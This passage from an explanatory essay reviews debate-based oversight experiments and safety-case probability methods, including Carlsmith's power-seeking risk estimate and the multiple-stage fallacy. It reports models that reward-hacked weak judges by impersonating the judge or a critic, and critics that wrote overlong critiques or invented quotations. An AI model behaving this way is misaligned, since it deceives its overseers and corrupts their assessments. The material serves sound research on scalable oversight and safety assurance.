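The experiments published in 2026 used a much simpler kind of debate, in which the judge reads a whole answer and the arguments about it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic helps a weak model judge the work of a stronger one. A proposer solved 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. The critic, another instance of the proposer's model, said whether it agreed with the answer and argued its case, and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The results are in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers:

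| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

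In the three successful pairs, the critic lowered the judge's miss rate, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted, by 7 to 10 percentage points and left false alarms roughly unchanged. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judges tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts, depending on the format, compared with 16% to 31% with a critic.

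Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a company can easily test both conditions on its own logs before it pays for a critic. It probably doesn't need to pay for a long exchange, because a single critique gave almost all the benefit, and letting the debaters reply to each other made no measurable difference to the verdicts.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models on the judge's verdicts. A model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style maths problems and earned a reward when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its answers. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and its reward in that role rose with how often the judge rejected the answer. The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model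 whose reward was based on the correct answers.

The larger difference appeared later in training, when the model trained without a critic learned to fool the judge and became less accurate, while the one trained with a critic stayed near its peak accuracy. Less than a third of the way through training without a critic, about 90% of the model's answers already contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic.

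The critic learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and shortening its responses, the critic often invented quotations from the answer it was criticizing. Letting the other side reply helped with the weakened judge but made no difference with the normal one. In a recursive debate, a critic like this might lead the judge to a true leaf that the judge is likely to reject.

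People seem to benefit from debate as well. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In the debates, two copies of the model each defended one of the statements over three turns of up to 100 words, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When participants instead questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

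The first group started well below the 50% expected from guessing and finished less than eight points above it. With roughly 100 people per condition, the nine-point difference between the two final scores could easily be due to chance, so the improvement within the debate group is the better evidence. Combining several participants' answers by vote raised the final accuracy to 62.5%, or to 65.3% when more confident participants had more weight, but discussion among the participants added no improvement.

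Results for model judges varied. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a change that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

None of these three studies tested recursive splitting. The judges always saw the complete answer or debate and were never asked to decide a large question from one small part of it. The results therefore don't show how often a challenger can find a false leaf, how often obfuscated arguments prevent this, or whether debaters can make useful arguments that stay under a sensitivity limit. The evidence from people is also limited. Barnes and Christiano's physics debates used recursion but produced only examples, with no measured success rate. In Ought's experiment with film reviews, judges assessed every step instead of following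 one path.

The payment company could measure this on logs with a single planted violation. Alice would argue that each log is safe, Bob would choose where to look, and neither would know where the violation is. With 1,000 leaves, Bob would reach the violation by guessing about once in 1,000 debates, so even a few successes in 100 would show that he does much better than chance.

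## Safety cases and risk estimates that multiply probabilities

The judges discussed so far have mostly answered yes-or-no questions about past events. Before the payment company lets its agent work for another year, it also has to estimate how likely the agent is to behave well. It can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The top claim might be that the agent can pay invoices of up to $10,000 for a year without unacceptable losses. Supporting claims might include "the agent recognizes forged invoices" and "the bank stops duplicate payments".

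Suppose there are ten such claims, all of them must be true, and the company is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, its confidence that all ten are true should be $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The same share of safe logs passes the ten-question checklist, but the 95% there was a rate the company could measure, while here it is a degree of belief. Unlike in a prover-estimator debate, no opponent has a reason to expose inconsistencies among the company's beliefs.

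Claims about the same agent are rarely independent. The rule that always holds is

$$P(A_1\wedge\dots\wedge A_n)=P(A_1)\,P(A_2\mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n\mid A_1\wedge\dots\wedge A_{n-1}),$$

where each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier claims are true. Much of the company's doubt about all ten claims may have one source, such as whether its test invoices resemble real ones. If the first claim turns out to be true, the tests were probably realistic, so the other nine become more believable. If each of them then deserves 99%, the product is $0.95\times0.99^9$, or 87%. If the company knows only the ten separate probabilities, its confidence in all ten claims could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, the same range as for the share of safe logs that pass the ten checks.

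### Carlsmith's estimate

A well-known calculation of this kind concerns harm instead of safety. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
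| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what gaining power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage (over $1 trillion, say) | 65% | 14% |
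| This grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the total as about 5%, described it as unstable, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Raising each of the first five probabilities by only about a seventh (65% to 74%, 80% to 91% and 40% to 46%) roughly doubles the original 5% to 10%. Few people could confidently say whether a premise about 2070 deserves 40% or 46%.

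### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argues that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages tends to give answers that are too low, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example is a 2015 estimate by the statistician Nate Silver, who split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Even odds at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance, and he won the nomination. His win doesn't prove that 2% was unreasonable, but the calculation has a weakness regardless of the result.

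In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis that Silver probably judged the later stages using beliefs from before the race began. Silver should have asked how Trump would do in June if Trump had already been winning in March. Even people who know this find it hard to change their beliefs enough in response to an event they are only imagining.

A small model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be popular or unpopular with the party's voters. A popular candidate gets through each stage 90% of the time and an unpopular one 10% of the time, so before the race each stage has a 50% probability:

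| How the forecaster treats later stages | Probabilities for the six stages | All six |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the earlier ones | 50% each | 1.6% |
| Updates, but not far enough | 50%, then 65% each | 5.8% |
| Updates correctly | 50%, 82%, 89%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 27% |

After two successes the candidate is almost certainly popular, so the remaining stages add little doubt. The first forecaster's answer is too low by a factor of 17, although each 50% estimate was correct on its own.

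The second problem is a reluctance to give high probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of late March 2016, when prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 75%. That implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention, and many readers would have found the 90% overconfident. A forecaster who never goes above 90% on any stage can give a ten-stage event at most 35%, and a twenty-stage event at most 12%. The article adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

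The third problem is that an event may happen without going through the listed stages. The product is the probability of the event happening by one route, so it is only a lower bound on the event's total probability.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises these objections to Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Soares assigns 85%, 95% and 95% to the three premises of a shorter version of the argument. These multiply to 77%, which Soares suspects is still too low because of the fallacy and the routes the argument leaves out. Carlsmith's probabilities for the same three premises multiply to about 5%. Multiplying too many stages can't alone explain the gap, since both of them multiplied the same three. Soares attributes it mainly to disagreements about AI itself, such as how suddenly dangerous abilities will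 appear.

Carlsmith anticipated the objection and accepts that all three problems are real. He tried to reduce the effect of the number of premises with the shorter version, and also restated the argument in terms of things going well. The versions agree, but this is weak evidence against bias because Carlsmith deliberately made their probabilities consistent.

Carlsmith agrees that his estimate is a lower bound even for catastrophes of this type, because they could happen by routes that don't satisfy every premise. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in the second premise. But he would be much less worried if he learned that any premise was false, which suggests that he considers the other routes fairly unlikely.

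According to the rest of the reply, some outcomes really do require many things to happen, and a forecaster who estimates the conclusion directly, or from very few premises, can overlook this. Showing that multiplication has biases also doesn't show that another method has smaller ones. This seems right, so the critics still have to show that direct estimates are better.

### Which way the error points

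When the stages share a cause, so that each makes the next more likely, a forecaster who fails to update gets a product that is too low. For a probability of harm, a low product makes the system look safer than it is. For a probability of safety, it makes the system look more dangerous. The same holds for omitted routes:

| The product estimates | If people don't update enough | If they omit other routes to the outcome |
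|---|---|---|
| The probability of harm | Harm looks too unlikely | Harm looks too unlikely |
| The probability of being safe | Safety looks too unlikely | Safety looks too unlikely |

Suppose the payment company estimates the chance of a large theft by listing six safeguards that a thief must get past and giving each a 50% chance of failing. Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 1.6%. If one careless administrator is responsible for all six safeguards, the first failure makes the others much more likely, and 1.6% may be far too low. A company that relies on this estimate may deploy an agent it should have kept back.

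In a safety case, multiplying the probabilities of the claims as if they were independent and all necessary usually delays a system that was safe enough. The claims may support each other, or another control may keep the agent safe when one claim is false. Anyone who lists ten things that must go right and gives each an 80% chance will conclude that there is only an 11% chance of avoiding disaster. A pessimist can exploit this, just as a sceptic can make harm look unlikely by listing many stages that must lead to it.

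A low product in a safety case can still be too high, although it is often described as conservative. If nobody has thought of a threat, the agent could be unsafe even if all ten claims are true, which is another form of coverage gap. The company should add a claim that the ten cover every serious threat. If it is only 80% confident of this, assuming the other ten claims are true, its overall confidence falls from 60% to 48%.

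### What decision analysts found

Decision analysts were studying split probability estimates long before anyone wrote safety cases for AI. Much of their work concerns a different kind of split, which averages instead of multiplying along a chain. To estimate the chance of a large overpayment next year, an expert might consider what happens if the company changes its accounting software (event $B$) and what happens if it doesn't:

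$$P(A)=P(A\mid B)\,P(B)+P(A\mid \neg B)\,P(\neg B).$$

*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) describes this method and cites *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988). The 1988 paper derives an expression for the random error of the combined estimate in terms of the characteristics of its parts, and compares it with the error of a direct estimate.

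A simple case shows when such a split helps. Suppose every estimate has an independent random error of 10 percentage points, and $B$ is as likely as not. If the expert knows $P(B)$ exactly, the errors in the two conditional estimates partly cancel, and the combined error is about 7 points. If the expert has to estimate $P(B)$ too, the combined error also depends on how far apart the two conditional probabilities are. It is still only about 7.5 points when they are 60% and 40%, but nearly 11 when they are 90% and 10%, which is worse than the 10-point error from asking directly.

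Multiplying probabilities compounds their errors, especially when the errors all run in the same direction. If ten probabilities that should be 50% are each estimated at 55%, the product is 2.6 times too high. If the errors are the same size but independent, with some too high and some too low, the product is typically off by about a third.

Reducing random error doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Divide and Conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) examined how splitting a judgment affects accuracy and calibration. An expert is well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

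In experiments, whether splitting a question helped depended on the kind of split. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) had business students answer 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by averaging over a related event as in the formula above. The split estimates were more accurate, and more consistent when the students repeated the questions, probably because combining estimates reduced random errors and made extreme answers less common. Another experiment was closer to what Carlsmith did. Untrained forecasters judged compound events, and multiplying their separate estimates gave results no better calibrated than their direct ones.

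Multiplying estimates can greatly reduce error for quantities that people find hard to imagine. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people, some of whom estimated a number directly while others estimated factors to multiply. For the number of car accidents in the United States each year, direct estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and multiplied estimates by a factor of 1.9. For the number of Argentine immigrants each year, a much smaller number, splitting increased the error from a factor of 5 to 47. People found the factors as hard to estimate as the answer, and their errors were not independent.

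These results suggest that splitting a very small probability, such as one in a million, might help a safety team that has good data on the parts, but MacGregor and Armstrong didn't test small probabilities. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post, found hardly any research on multiplying probabilities for yes/no forecasts, and its discussion concluded that the evidence for and against splitting is about equally weak. The post suggests that four forecasters could make 70 forecasts, some split and some direct, in under six hours.

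A company can compare its experts' split estimates with their direct ones. Gomez and colleagues asked 96 people to predict three events, including whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. Participants gave a direct probability, then estimated the action's chance of success and the minimum chance the person would need to try it. Nearly 64% contradicted themselves at least once, for example by saying that May probably wouldn't act even though they put her chance of success above the minimum she would need. Most didn't change their direct forecast afterwards, so an analyst should point out the conflict and ask about it.

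### How much confidence a safety case deserves

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to put a number on part of an argument about cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby for building and challenging safety cases. The claim was that if criminals used an AI system for a new type of attack, the developer would detect it and take the system offline within seven days. This requires detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five, and shutting the system down within one more. Barrett and colleagues chose the following probabilities for illustration:

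| Step | The evidence supports it | The evidence is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 60% | 80% |
| Revision within five days | 90% | 90% |
| Shutdown within one day | 80% | 70% |

A seventh component, that the three steps together establish the claim, got 80%. The product of all seven is 17%. Their other method, the sum of doubts, subtracts every doubt from 100%. Here the doubts total 150%, so the method gives a lower bound of zero. Barrett and colleagues list independence among its assumptions, but the bound holds whether or not the doubts are independent.

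To reach 95% confidence in this one claim, each of the seven components needs about 99.3% under either method. If the components were either all true or all false, 95% confidence in each would be enough, but nobody could simply assume that. Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be extremely hard to justify. The claim is also only a fragment of a full safety case, and even 95% confidence in the full case might be too low if the possible harm is catastrophic.

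The calculation also penalizes careful work. If one team writes down an assumption and assigns it a 95% probability, while another relies on the same assumption without mentioning it, the second team's case gets the higher score. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest correcting for this by manually raising the confidence of more detailed arguments, but the final number then depends partly on the judgment of whoever makes the correction.

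They advise caution about absolute numbers and recommend using them mainly for less critical systems. Barrett and colleagues agree that the numbers are hard to defend, but find that producing them can improve a safety case by showing which doubts matter most. They leave open whether any practical method could justify the very high confidence that catastrophic risks would require. Some doubts may not have a meaningful probability. For example, a developer may plan to monitor for unforeseen attacks, but can hardly estimate how often the monitoring will miss them.

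Barrett and colleagues tried to make the estimates easier to reproduce by having language models play the experts in a Delphi process, in which experts give estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. This might produce the same number each time, but, like repeated judging, it won't remove an error that all the models share.

Confidence in a safety argument is different from the probability that the system is safe. Barrett and colleagues compare it to confidence in a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and has been right 19 times out of 20. A developer might have little confidence in the claim that there is no cyber risk, but much more in the claim that the chance of losses above a certain amount is at most 1%. The 17% above likewise doesn't mean an 83% chance of disaster, because the developer might take eight days to shut the system down, or no such attack might ever happen.

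A safety case can also use several lines of evidence for one claim. If two independent arguments each have a 90% chance of being sound, and either is enough to establish the claim, there is a 99% chance that at least one is sound. For the payment agent, one argument could rest on tests with forged invoices and the other on a bank limit that blocks large losses whatever the agent does. A second set of tests written by the same person would add much less, because it could miss the same failures as the first.

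The numbers are more useful for deciding what to investigate next. In the cyberattack example, settling one doubt about detection might raise that component from 60% to 85% and the total from 17% to 25%. Settling a doubt about shutdown might raise its component from 80% to 90%, but the total only to 20%. Under the product method, this ranking doesn't depend on the other five components, so the developer can use it even if those estimates are poor. Under Assurance 2.0, however, a high total can't override an unresolved doubt. Until someone resolves the doubt or explicitly accepts the remaining risk, the affected claim and every claim above it count as unsupported.
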